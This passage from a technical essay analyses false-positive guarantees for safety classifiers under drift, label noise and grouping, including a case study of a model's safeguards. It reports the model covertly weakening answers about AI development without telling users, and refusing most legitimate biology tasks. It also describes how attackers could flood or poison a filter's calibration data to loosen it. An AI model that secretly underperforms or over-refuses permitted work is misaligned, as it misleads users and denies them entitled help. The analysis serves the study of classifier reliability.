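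An operator normally has to estimate the weights, but this does not require labels on the new traffic. A classifier that estimates the probability that a message is new is enough, because the odds of "new" against "old" are proportional to the ratio, and the constant cancels out of the p-value. Unlabelled traffic includes harmful messages, but the ratio for all messages is still proportional to the ratio for harmless ones if the chance that a given text is harmless has not changed. This assumption, called *covariate shift*, allows the mix of inputs to change but not the relation between an input and its label. The guarantee is exact only for the true ratio, and estimation errors weaken it.

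Weighting cannot correct for a kind of message that is absent from the calibration set, because there are no examples to weight more heavily. Tibshirani and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. In practice, weighting also causes trouble when a kind of message has become much more common since calibration. A new message's own weight appears in the numerator of its p-value, so a message of this kind gets a high p-value whatever its score. When the calibration weights add up to 2,000 and the target is 1%, the system can never flag a message whose weight exceeds about 20. The bound on the false-positive rate still holds, but the system misses every harmful message of that kind.

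The high-confidence guarantee also has a weighted version, but *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) again assumes that the ratio is known. Ordinary weighting fails when users react to the threshold, because it requires the new distribution to be independent of the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes a weighted method for *feedback covariate shift*, where the new inputs depend on the calibration data, but the weights must reflect the form of that dependence. A scientist who uses a model to choose the next experiments may know this form, but an operator does not know how users will respond to each possible threshold.

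### Giving older messages less weight

Barber and colleagues take a different approach, which needs no density ratio. The operator fixes the weights in advance, for example by giving each message a weight slightly lower than the next more recent one. If the messages are independent and $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of calibration message i and that of the new message, the average FPR is at most

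$$\alpha+\frac{2\sum_i w_i d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

Their general version allows dependent messages. It replaces $2d_i$ with a measure of how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if message i and the new message swapped places.

Suppose the traffic drifts steadily, so that the distance is close to zero for the most recent of the 2,000 calibration messages and 2% for the oldest. Multiplying the weight by a constant ρ for each step back in time gives these results:

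| ρ | Sum of weights | Penalty added to the target | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 2,000 | 2.0 points | 0.05% |
| 0.999 | 864 | 1.4 points | 0.12% |
| 0.995 | 199 | 0.4 points | 0.50% |

Faster discounting lowers the penalty but leaves fewer messages to work with. At a target of 0.1%, both discounted versions would flag nothing.

The operator cannot calculate the penalty, because the distances are unknown. The weights reflect a belief that recent messages are more relevant, and the bound describes what follows if that belief is correct. If there was no drift, the original guarantee still holds, whereas weighting by an incorrect density ratio can lose it even then. When Barber and colleagues tested both methods on Australian electricity data, the ordinary method fell far short of its 90% target over a long stretch, while the discounted one stayed close to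 it.

Giving recent messages more weight requires labels after deployment, so reviewers must keep confirming new harmless messages. This method also handles gradual drift much better than sudden change, since a kind of message that first appeared this morning is missing even from last week's calibration messages.

### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about the data and change the promise instead. Applied to false positives, their method keeps a working target $\alpha_t$, flags a message when its p-value is at most $\alpha_t$, and updates the target after each harmless message:

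$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the system flagged the harmless message and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A false positive lowers the working target sharply, and each harmless message that passes raises it a little.

The proof needs only arithmetic. If the working target falls below 0, the system flags nothing, so the next step must raise it. If it rises above 1, the system flags everything, so the next step must lower it. The target therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. But its total movement over T messages is γ times the difference between the expected number of false positives, αT, and the actual number. That difference cannot grow without limit, and so

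$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This holds for any sequence of messages, including one that an adversary chose.

Gibbs and Candès predicted share-price volatility with γ = 0.005 and a target error rate of 10%. They examined 12 stocks and displayed four on which a fixed target clearly failed. On those four, the adaptive method's error rate over two-year windows varied no more than it would if errors occurred independently with probability 10%.

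A target of 1% is much more demanding. With the same step size, the bound on the difference is 199/T. After 2,000 harmless messages, it permits an average FPR of almost 11%, and lowering that limit to 1.1% takes 199,000 harmless messages. The threshold also becomes less stable. Two false positives in a row cut the working target from 1% to 0.01%, which is below the lowest p-value that 2,000 calibration messages can give. The system then flags nothing, harmful or harmless, until eight more harmless messages have passed. A smaller step would make the threshold steadier, but the guarantee would take correspondingly longer to become useful.

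Even when the long-run average FPR is exactly on target, the FPR on a particular day can be far from it. If traffic is constant, a filter that flags nobody for 99 days and every harmless user on the hundredth has an average FPR of 1%. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds over shorter periods, but turning them into error rates at each moment requires a smoothness assumption about the scores.

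Controlling the average too tightly can also do harm when nothing has shifted. The bound above allows the total number of false positives to differ from its target by at most 199, however long the system runs. If a filter had a constant FPR of exactly 1%, its false-positive count over ten million harmless messages would have a standard deviation of 315, so it would miss the target by more than 199 more often than not. The adaptive rule therefore has to move away from the correct threshold to cancel out random variation.

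*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows when this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If the average may differ from the target by an amount that shrinks like one over the square root of T, or more slowly, an algorithm can satisfy the limit on every sequence and still match the ordinary rank rule's rate of error on stable data. It follows the rank rule except when the limit requires it to intervene. A stricter limit necessarily causes larger departures from the right threshold, and the adaptive rule with a constant step enforces the strictest kind.

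All of these methods require the operator to learn, after each decision, whether the message was harmless. If the filter flags few messages, the operator could approximate this by reviewing every flagged message and treating the rest as harmless. This would count missed harmful messages as harmless, which makes little difference when harmful messages are rare. Review delays matter more, because the threshold does not change until the outcomes arrive.

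### Monitoring that is valid at every time

An operator may prefer to keep the threshold fixed and monitor for problems. Repeating the exact binomial test every day would raise too many false alarms. A sequential test avoids this by measuring the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis.

The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and takes a stream of messages that reviewers have confirmed as harmless. It multiplies the stake by 2 whenever the system flagged the message and by 0.98/0.99 whenever it did not. If the chance of a flag is at most 1% each time, whatever has happened before, the stake cannot be expected to grow:

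$$0.01\times 2+0.99\times\frac{0.98}{0.99}=1.$$

By Ville's inequality, a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The operator can therefore check after every message and raise an alarm when the stake has grown 20-fold, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In 2021, Podkopaev and Ramdas applied sequential tests to the error rates of deployed models.

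If the FPR doubles to 2%, this monitor raises the alarm after an average of 770 to 940 harmless messages. If the target is 0.05% and the FPR doubles to 0.1%, the corresponding monitor takes 15,500 to 19,100 messages. The alarm level should also reflect what the threshold guarantees. Nearly half of the thresholds set by the rank rule exceed 1% without any shift, so a monitor that tests for 1% would eventually raise many alarms about thresholds that were working as designed.

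Barber and colleagues mention related work by Vovk and others that tests exchangeability itself. These tests compare each new message's rank with the ranks expected when order carries no information. They can detect many kinds of change, including ones that lower the FPR, so an alarm does not necessarily mean that harmless users are worse off.

To monitor the FPR directly, an operator needs human labels for a random sample of traffic. The operator can monitor the flag rate without labels, but a rise may come from a wave of harmful messages rather than a higher FPR. Bista and colleagues point out that monitoring can prompt an operator to recalibrate or switch to human review, but does not restore the guarantee.

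### Harmless content made to trigger a filter

Some people may produce harmless content because a filter will flag it, perhaps to overwhelm the reviewers or to get someone else's account suspended. If such content makes up 2% of harmless traffic and the system always flags it, the FPR for a target of 1% is again 2.98%. Here, though, the people producing the content control its share of traffic and can raise it to 20%.

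The repairs are weak against this. Density ratios do not describe content invented after they were estimated. The adaptive rule keeps its long-run average only by raising the threshold after each false positive. A person who sends enough harmless messages that trigger the filter can therefore make it more lenient towards harmful ones. Bista and colleagues also list contamination of the calibration pool as a threat. In the running example, 20 planted messages that outscore all the genuine ones would put the threshold above every genuine calibration score.

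Apple's plan to detect child abuse images is a well-known case of a system with a very small stated error rate facing deliberate interference. In August 2021, Apple announced that it would compare photos bound for its iCloud storage service with a database of known images, and put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. By the rule of three, confirming this directly would take about three trillion account-years without an error, so the figure had to come from a calculation based on the error rate for single photos and the number of matches required. That calculation applies to the photos that people ordinarily store.

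Within weeks, outside researchers had extracted a version of the matching program from Apple's software and made harmless images that it matched to unrelated ones. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second, independent check on its servers would guard against such images. The company postponed the plan in September 2021, after objections mostly about privacy and government surveillance, and abandoned it in December 2022.

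## Deciding what counts as a false positive

A false positive is a flagged message that somebody decided was harmless, so every bound on the false-positive rate depends on those decisions. The policy may leave some cases undecided, reviewers may apply it wrongly, and the messages they review may be an unrepresentative sample.

### Two policies, two false-positive rates

Some questions are *dual-use*. For example, a chemistry student and a poisoner could use the same words to ask how to purify a toxin. One policy allows such questions because most people who ask them are students, and another forbids them because the answer could do great harm. Blocking one is a false positive under the first policy and a correct decision under the second.

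Suppose 40 of the operator's 2,000 calibration messages are dual-use questions, and 13 of the 19 messages above the threshold are dual-use questions. Under the permissive policy, the threshold flags 19 of 2,000 harmless messages, or 0.95%. Under the strict policy, only 1,960 of the messages are harmless, and the same threshold flags 6 of them, or 0.31%.

The choice of policy also changes the threshold. An operator who follows the strict policy removes the 40 dual-use questions and applies the rank rule to the remaining 1,960 messages, which allows 18 of them to score above the threshold instead of 6. If 25 of the dual-use questions also score above the new threshold, the classifier flags 43 of the original 2,000 messages. For a user who thinks those questions are legitimate, the false-positive rate is about 2.2%, even though the operator can still truthfully claim a guarantee of 1%.

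Published test results depend on the same choice. The Qwen3Guard models label borderline content "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). On one test set, the four-billion-parameter model's F1 score (an average of precision and detection rate) was 84.8 in strict mode and 40.5 in loose mode. The report's averages use whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark, which in effect chooses the policy after seeing the results. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that most guard models and benchmarks assume one fixed policy, and it trains and tests an image classifier under five policies.

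No statistical method can determine which policy to use, but an operator can write a rule for borderline cases before anyone labels them, or report the false-positive rate under both readings. If reviewers settle these cases by personal taste, the bound applies to an unwritten mixture of their individual policies. Leaving borderline cases out of the calibration set is worse, because the deployed system will still have to score them.

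### Ten wrong labels in each direction

Suppose the policy is clear but reviewers make mistakes, and 10 of the 2,000 messages they labeled harmless are actually harmful. Suppose also that these 10 have the highest scores. The rank rule still sets the threshold at the 20th-highest score, but only 9 of the 19 messages above it are harmless. The threshold is therefore the 10th-highest of 1,990 harmless scores, and the average FPR is 10/1,991, or about 0.5%. The system flags about half as many harmless messages as the operator was willing to accept, and it misses more harmful ones than it would with correct labels.

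Mislabelled messages affect stricter rules more. The umbrella rule leaves 12 messages above the threshold, only 2 of which would be harmless, so the average FPR would be 0.15%. At a target of 0.1%, two mislabelled messages are enough to put the threshold above every harmless message in the set.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version. If the calibration set contains n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful messages, the average FPR under the rank rule is at most

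$$\alpha-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,\big(1-\alpha-\bar F_1\big),$$

where $\bar F_1$ is the expected share of the mislabelled harmful messages that score at or below the threshold. When all 10 score above it, the bound is 0.5%. When all 10 score below it, because they fooled the classifier as well as the reviewers, the bound is 1.005%. Harmful messages in the calibration set can therefore do almost no damage to the false-positive guarantee. The damage is to detection.

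Mistakes in the other direction are much more dangerous. Suppose all 2,000 messages are harmless, but reviewers wrongly mark the 10 highest-scoring ones as harmful and remove them. The rank rule then picks the 19th-highest of the remaining 1,990 scores, which is the 29th-highest of the original 2,000, and the average FPR rises to 29/2,001, or 1.45%. Under the umbrella rule, the chance that the deployed threshold's FPR exceeds 1% is supposed to be at most 5%, but here it is about 72%.

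In these examples, the mistakes fall on the highest-scoring messages, where they matter most. If reviewers removed 10 harmless messages at random, the operator would lose only a little data. Experiments that add random noise are therefore reassuring only about a fairly mild problem. In *IntroConformal* (2026), a system withholds doubtful claims that a vision-language model makes about images. Randomly flipping 15% of the calibration labels cut the system's measured risk from 5.4% to under 0.1% but raised its abstention rate from 25% to 77%. Reviewers' real mistakes probably cluster on difficult cases, which also tend to have high scores.

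An operator who suspects that harmful messages have slipped into the calibration set may be tempted to delete the highest-scoring ones. Bashari and colleagues tested this on six image collections with a target FPR of 1%, and compared it with having a person check the 50 highest-scoring examples and remove only the real outliers:

| Outliers in calibration set | FPR, uncleaned | FPR, top scores deleted unchecked | FPR, top 50 checked | Extra detection from a perfectly clean set |
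|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 96% |

Deleting examples without checking them pushed the FPR above the limit every time. The researchers deleted exactly as many examples as there were outliers, but some of the deleted examples were normal ones with high scores. Checking the top 50 kept the FPR within the limit and recovered all of the lost detection at 1% contamination and about four fifths of it at 5%. Using the same 50 labels to build a small clean calibration set did not help, because 50 examples are too few to support a target of 1%.

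Bashari and colleagues also prove that checking the top scores adds at most 1/(n₀ + 1) to the bound, provided that the number checked is no more than α(n + 1). In the running example, that means checking the top 20, which adds at most 0.05 percentage points. The reviewers should not know why they received these messages. If they assume that a high-scoring message must be harmful, the result is the same as deleting the messages unchecked.

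### The label-noise-adjusted algorithm

An operator who knows how many labels are wrong can recover some of the lost detection without checking individual messages. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) adapts the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm to do this.

Let m₀ be the share of messages labelled harmless that really are harmless, and m₁ the share of messages labelled harmful that are in fact harmless. Let A(t) and B(t) be the shares of the two labelled groups that score above t. If mistakes depend only on a message's true class, each labelled group is a simple mixture of truly harmless and truly harmful messages. Solving the two mixture equations for the true false-positive rate gives

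$$\mathrm{FPR}(t)=A(t)-\frac{1-m_0}{m_0-m_1}\,\big(B(t)-A(t)\big).$$

Suppose 0.5% of the "harmless" labels and 5% of the "harmful" labels are wrong, and a threshold flags 1% of the examples labeled harmless and 60% of those labeled harmful. Correcting for the label errors lowers the measured FPR of 1% by 0.005/0.945 × 0.59, or 0.31 percentage points. The true FPR is therefore about 0.69%, and the operator can use a lower threshold.

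The algorithm divides the messages labelled harmless into three parts, one to train the classifier, one to supply candidate thresholds and one to estimate the correction. It divides the messages labelled harmful into two parts, one for training and one for estimating the correction. For each candidate threshold, it computes the umbrella algorithm's upper bound on A(t) and subtracts the estimated correction. It then picks the lowest threshold for which the result is within the target.

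Nobody knows m₀ and m₁ exactly, so the operator has to supply guesses, and the guesses must not overstate the number of wrong labels. Yao and colleagues show why with a collection of 4,601 emails in which they deliberately made 5% of the labels in each group wrong. They set a limit of 10% on the FPR and accepted a 10% chance of breaking it. Over 1,000 repetitions with a random forest, a standard type of classifier, the results were:

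| Assumed share of wrong labels | Repetitions that broke the limit | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0% | 15.2% |
| 3% | 1.9% | 14.3% |
| 5% (correct) | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| 7% | 23.8% | 10.2% |

More data does not correct an overestimate of the noise. In a simulation with the same error in the assumed noise, the share of classifiers that exceeded the limit rose from 13.6% with 200 examples per class to 46.2% with 2,000. Even when the guesses were right on average, classifiers exceeded the limit about 20% of the time, because half of such guesses are too high.

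The theorem behind the algorithm is also weaker than the original umbrella guarantee. It limits the chance of exceeding the target to δ plus several terms that shrink as the samples grow. Two of those terms have no stated size. Three others depend on a small safety margin, which Yao and colleagues set to zero in their main experiments. With no margin, each of the three equals 2, so the bound is greater than 1 and places no limit on the probability. The evidence that the algorithm works at realistic sample sizes is therefore experimental.

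The assumption about how mistakes arise is harder to accept. It requires the harmful messages that reviewers miss to be typical harmful messages, but reviewers are more likely to miss subtle ones. If those score lower than the average harmful message, the formula subtracts too much and the threshold ends up too low. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the clean-label threshold in a related problem, but it also requires that the noise level be known and that mistakes not depend on the input once the true label is fixed. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) notes that, without such knowledge, a conformal guarantee built on noisy labels holds for those labels but does not carry over to the true ones.

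An operator who cares mainly about the false-positive guarantee is safer leaving this kind of noise uncorrected. The correction is worth considering when detection has become much worse and there is good evidence for a minimum number of wrong labels.

### Labels made by language models

Researchers increasingly use language models as labellers because human review is slow and expensive. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4o to mark claims as correct or incorrect, and reports an F1 score of 0.898 against human judgement on 40 claims. This is very little evidence, since even perfect agreement on 40 claims would give an exact 95% upper bound of 7.2% on GPT-4o's error rate.

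Most of the disagreements in that check were correct claims that GPT-4o had marked as incorrect. Such errors are fairly harmless when the aim is to filter out false claims. But if a model labelling harmless messages made the same kind of error, it would remove borderline examples from the calibration set and push the false-positive rate above the target. A language model may also mislabel harmless messages because of the same wording that raises the classifier's score, so its errors could fall on the highest-scoring messages.

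One way to use these labels safely is to measure the labeller's errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, certify that a failure rate is below a limit α by combining a small set of human labels with a much larger set from a language-model judge. If the judge catches a share d of real failures and wrongly reports a share f of successes, then a true failure rate of α produces a reported rate of

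$$f+(d-f)\,\alpha.$$

The human labels provide estimates of d and f. The test then checks whether the judge's reported rate is below this figure by a margin that accounts for the uncertainty in both samples.

An operator could use the same test to check that less than 1% of a calibration archive is harmful. A judge that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly marks 2% of harmless ones would mark 2.88% of an archive that is exactly 1% harmful. If the operator estimates f, the rate of wrong marks, from 500 harmless messages labelled by people, the margin is about 1 percentage point, so the archive passes only if the judge marks less than about 1.9% of it. This judge marks 2% of even a completely harmless archive, so that archive would usually fail. Having the judge label more messages wouldn't fix this, because the margin is limited by the number of human labels.

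Feng and colleagues describe their error control as finite-sample, but their theorem adds error terms of unspecified size and relies on normal approximations. They acknowledge that these approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest using Clopper–Pearson bounds instead. Their opening simulation used a limit of 25%, where the approximation is much more reliable than at 1%. They also leave open the case in which humans disagree about the right label, which is common in judgments about safety. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates failure rates from the same two kinds of data with a different statistical method, and also starts by assuming a reliable ground truth.

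A simpler solution is to keep language-model labels out of the final calibration. One experiment in *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses language models to score 500 examples at an earlier stage, then calibrates on 400 separate examples rated by people. Any mistakes by the models can then make the predictions less useful, but the guarantee still refers to human judgement.

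### How messages reach the reviewers

Even with perfect labels, an unrepresentative sample can give a misleading false-positive rate. Bista and colleagues list three usual sources of confirmed-legitimate emails: those the system cleared automatically, those analysts reviewed, and those customers confirmed. None of these is a random sample of legitimate email.

Messages that a filter cleared automatically have already lost the hardest cases. Suppose earlier filters removed the most suspicious-looking 1% of harmless messages, so that none of them entered the calibration set, and the new classifier flags all of them. Its false-positive rate is

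$$0.99\times 1\%+0.01\times 100\%=1.99\%.$$

Keeping the earlier filters in front of the new classifier does not help users, because the filters then block the 1% and the classifier flags 1% of the rest, which gives the same total.

The error can also compound if an operator recalibrates every month on the messages that last month's threshold let through. Each new threshold then flags a further 1% of what remains. With the same classifier and steady traffic, the twelfth threshold would flag 11.4% of harmless messages (1 − 0.99¹²), although every monthly report would show a rate of 1%.

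Messages that analysts have reviewed and cleared tend to have the opposite bias, because analysts mostly see messages that a filter has flagged. A calibration set full of them makes the threshold too high, which protects harmless users but lets more harmful messages through.

Appeals are a poor substitute for either source, because many people whose messages are wrongly flagged never appeal. Suppose the system flags 100 of 10,000 harmless messages and 20 of the senders appeal successfully. The apparent FPR is 0.2%, and the exact binomial formula gives a 95% upper bound of 0.29%, but the true rate is 1%. If the reversals were correct, successful appeals establish only a minimum number of false positives.

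Bista and colleagues recommend sampling so that the calibration set has the same mix of features as live traffic, such as the proportion of emails with full headers. This corrects only for recorded features. A more reliable method is to draw messages at random from all incoming traffic, before any filter acts, and have people label them without seeing the scores. If 1% of messages are harmful, the operator would need to review only about 2,020 to find 2,000 harmless ones.

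### What the flag rate shows without labels

An operator can bound the FPR with hardly any labels when harmful messages are rare. Write r for the flag rate, π for the prevalence and D for the detection rate. Flags come either from harmless messages or from harmful ones, so

$$r=(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}+\pi D.$$

D lies between 0 and 1, which gives limits in both directions:

$$\frac{r-\pi}{1-\pi}\;\le\;\mathrm{FPR}\;\le\;\frac{r}{1-\pi}.$$

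The upper limit assumes that every flag is wrong, and the lower limit assumes that the classifier catches every harmful message. For the 10,000 messages in the first example, the upper limit is 1.91% and the lower limit is 0.90%.

The upper limit on the FPR requires only a rough upper bound on the prevalence, π. If π is at most 10%, the FPR is at most 1.11 times the flag rate. If reviewers look at 29 random messages and find none harmful, they can conclude with 95% confidence that π is at most 10%.

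An operator can use the same inequality to set a threshold from unlabelled messages. If the calibration set is 2,000 random messages from all traffic, the rank rule keeps the average flag rate at or below 1%. At a prevalence of 1%, the average FPR is then at most 1%/0.99, or 1.01%. The harmful messages in the sample raise the threshold, as the mislabelled ones did, which again lowers detection. If 2% of traffic were harmful, a system that flagged 1% of all messages could catch at most half of the harmful messages.

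A low flag rate is no evidence that a classifier catches harmful messages. A system that flagged one query in 2,000 at random would have the same 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured in production.

One advantage of the upper limit over a bound based on labels is that it hardly depends on the policy. If dual-use questions make up 2% of traffic, classing them as harmful instead of harmless adds two percentage points to the prevalence but raises the limit by only about 2% of its value. With a flag rate of 0.5% and a prevalence of 1% before the change, the limit rises from 0.505% under the permissive policy to 0.515% under the strict one.

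## From an average rate to users, groups and volumes

A false-positive rate of 1% could mean that a system flags each harmless user about once in every 100 messages, or that it flags every message from one user in 100 and none from anyone else. The bounds described so far allow both, because they limit an average over all harmless messages.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026. Classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions" and warned that most requests about biology and chemistry would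 fall back. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked".

These statements are compatible. Suppose that 3% of sessions involve biology and all of them trigger a classifier, while only 1% of other sessions do. The overall rate is then

$$0.03\times 100\%+0.97\times 1\%=3.97\%.$$

The 3% is invented, since the announcement doesn't break down sessions by subject, but the same arithmetic applies to any group. If a group accounts for a share g of sessions, its rate is at most the overall rate divided by g. An overall rate of 5% therefore allows a rate as high as 100% for any group with less than 5% of sessions.

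The launch figure is not a false-positive rate either, because it includes sessions in which the classifiers were right and counts a session with one diverted request the same as a session in which every request was diverted. Whether diverting a question about toxins was a mistake depends on the policy. Anthropic said its classifiers deliberately block some content that is very likely benign, as a safety margin, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

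The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but some users benefited more than others. The update mainly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology. Anthropic said that requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, later tested the successor model, Fable 5.1. The model refused all of the company's long-horizon tasks and nearly all of its tasks on biosecurity and therapeutics.

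Independent testers found similar differences between subjects. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. On a separate set of professional work tasks, Artificial Analysis recorded only 2%. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected figures from several testers:

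| Test of Claude Fable 5 | Share of tasks diverted or refused |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 2% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten tests combined) | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for AI agents) | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |
| ProgramBench (programming) | 100% |

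The 2% comes from Artificial Analysis's page. None of these rates describes ordinary use, because test designers choose questions for difficulty, not to match what customers ask. The rates are also measured per task, so 8% of tasks does not contradict 5% of sessions. But the people running these tests were presumably not planning attacks, so most of the interventions would be false positives unless the policy forbids the subject itself.

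An average score can also hide the problem. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a results page from the testing company Vals AI, refusals mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the set, Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. The difference comes from refused questions that Opus 4.8 got right, so the classifiers must have stopped more than 37% of the questions. The same change in scoring lowered the result on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.1% to 74.9%.

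The effect of a false positive depends on how people use the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the user gets an answer from the weaker model, while developers who connect their software directly get a refusal unless they have switched on the fallback. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that diverted requests still count towards the bill. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. These were different tasks, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the harm.

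A restriction that affects a tiny share of total traffic can still affect a large share of one profession's requests. At launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). If people doing such work sent 0.1% of all traffic, 0.03% would be 30% of their requests. Anthropic made the restriction visible after complaints. Before then, the people affected could not report mistakes because they had no way to know that their answers had been weakened.

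### Why no method can protect every kind of message

Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a predictor whose error rate is 5% overall, 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both groups could be unhappy with the 5% figure. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose predictions are right 95% of the time overall but never for patients under 25.

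The natural remedy would be a bound for each individual kind of message, however narrowly defined. For any message x that a harmless user might send, the system would flag x with probability at most 1%, where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. A distribution-free version would have to hold whatever harmless users write. Such a guarantee is possible only for a system that hardly detects anything. The argument, for 2,000 calibration messages, is short:

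1. Choose any message x, including one that is plainly harmful.
2. Imagine traffic in which x makes up one in ten million harmless messages, perhaps because a few people have a legitimate reason to send it. The guarantee covers all possible traffic, so it covers this traffic too, and the method may flag x with probability at most 1%.
3. A calibration set of 2,000 messages from this traffic has at most a 0.02% chance of containing x. If x is absent, the set looks exactly like one from traffic in which no harmless user ever sends x.
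4. The method has only the calibration set to go on. In traffic where x is always harmful, it therefore flags x with probability at most 1.02%.
5. The "one in ten million" was arbitrary. Making x rarer in the imagined traffic brings the limit as close to 1% as we like.

In symbols, if x makes up a share ε of the imagined harmless traffic, then

$$P(\text{the system flags }x)\le \alpha+n\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\varepsilon>0,$$

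and so the probability is at most α. Since x could be any message, the system flags no message with probability above 1%, and its detection rate cannot exceed 1%. An operator could do as well by ignoring the messages and flagging 1% of them at random.

This argument adapts a proof from the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Vovk's own result is about methods that return a set of plausible labels. He shows that if such a method has this kind of guarantee, its set must include each label with probability at least 1 − α, for almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly. Flagging a message means ruling out the label "harmless", which such a method can do with probability at most α.

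Further assumptions can overcome the argument, but a larger calibration set cannot, because we can always imagine a rarer message. If similar messages are about equally likely to be harmless, an operator can learn about x from its neighbours. Barber and colleagues cite methods that, under such assumptions, approach the individual guarantee as the sample grows. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes a method by Zhang and Candès that comes close to that guarantee by assuming that the scores follow a mixture distribution. Distribution-free methods were meant to avoid relying on such assumptions, which an operator cannot fully check.

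A weaker promise would cover every group that makes up at least 5% of harmless traffic. An easy way to keep it is to hold the overall rate to 0.05%, because a group with 5% of the traffic and a rate above 1% would by itself push the overall rate above 0.05%. With 2,000 calibration messages and the rank rule, this means using the highest calibration score as the threshold, so the system would miss far more harmful messages.

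Barber and colleagues prove that, for predicting numerical outcomes, no distribution-free method does essentially better than this kind of blunt solution. The reason is simple for a classifier with a fixed threshold. Suppose it flags 0.5% of harmless messages. A group containing all of those messages, plus enough unflagged ones to make up 5% of the traffic, has a false-positive rate of 10%, whatever the classifier. A promise about *every* group therefore includes groups assembled from the classifier's own mistakes, even though nobody had such groups in mind.

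### Separate thresholds for groups named in advance

An operator who lists the groups before calibrating can get a useful guarantee by applying the rank rule within each group. A new biology message is then ranked only against the harmless biology messages in the calibration set.

When all the messages are exchangeable, those in any one group are exchangeable with each other, so the rank argument works inside the group. The average guarantee then holds for each group separately. (Calibrating on harmless messages alone is already an instance of this, with the label as the group.)

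In the earlier example with 200 coding messages among the 2,000, a common threshold flagged 6% of harmless coding messages and 0.4% of the rest. With separate thresholds, the operator can leave one coding message and 17 others above their thresholds, which makes the average rate just under 1% in both groups. The total number of false positives hardly changes, but coding users get far fewer and everybody else gets more than twice as many. The system also misses more harmful coding requests and catches more of the other harmful ones.

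Vovk measured the effect on a public collection of 4,601 emails, with a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits, one common calibration gave an average error rate of 3.6% on legitimate email and 9.1% on spam. Calibrating the two separately gave 5.1% and 5.2%. Under the common calibration, the error rate was also lower for messages with many dollar signs (2.9%) than for messages with few (6.7%), the opposite of what one might expect. Operators may guess wrongly which groups have high error rates under a common threshold, so it is worth measuring the rate for each group.

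The main drawback is the need for more data. If the operator divides the 2,000 messages equally among 20 groups, each group has 100, and the rank rule has to use the highest score in each group. The rates still average 1%, but they vary widely. Each group has about a 5% chance of a true rate above 3%, so on average one of the 20 will exceed that rate.

A high-confidence guarantee for all 20 groups takes more. To keep the total failure probability at 5%, the operator can allow each group 0.25%, and the umbrella rule's minimum for a target of 1% becomes

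$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.0025}{\ln 0.99}=596.1,$$

which means 597 harmless messages per group, or 11,940 in all. With exactly 597, each threshold is its group's highest score and the average false-positive rate is only 0.17%, so much of the permitted 1% goes unused and detection suffers.

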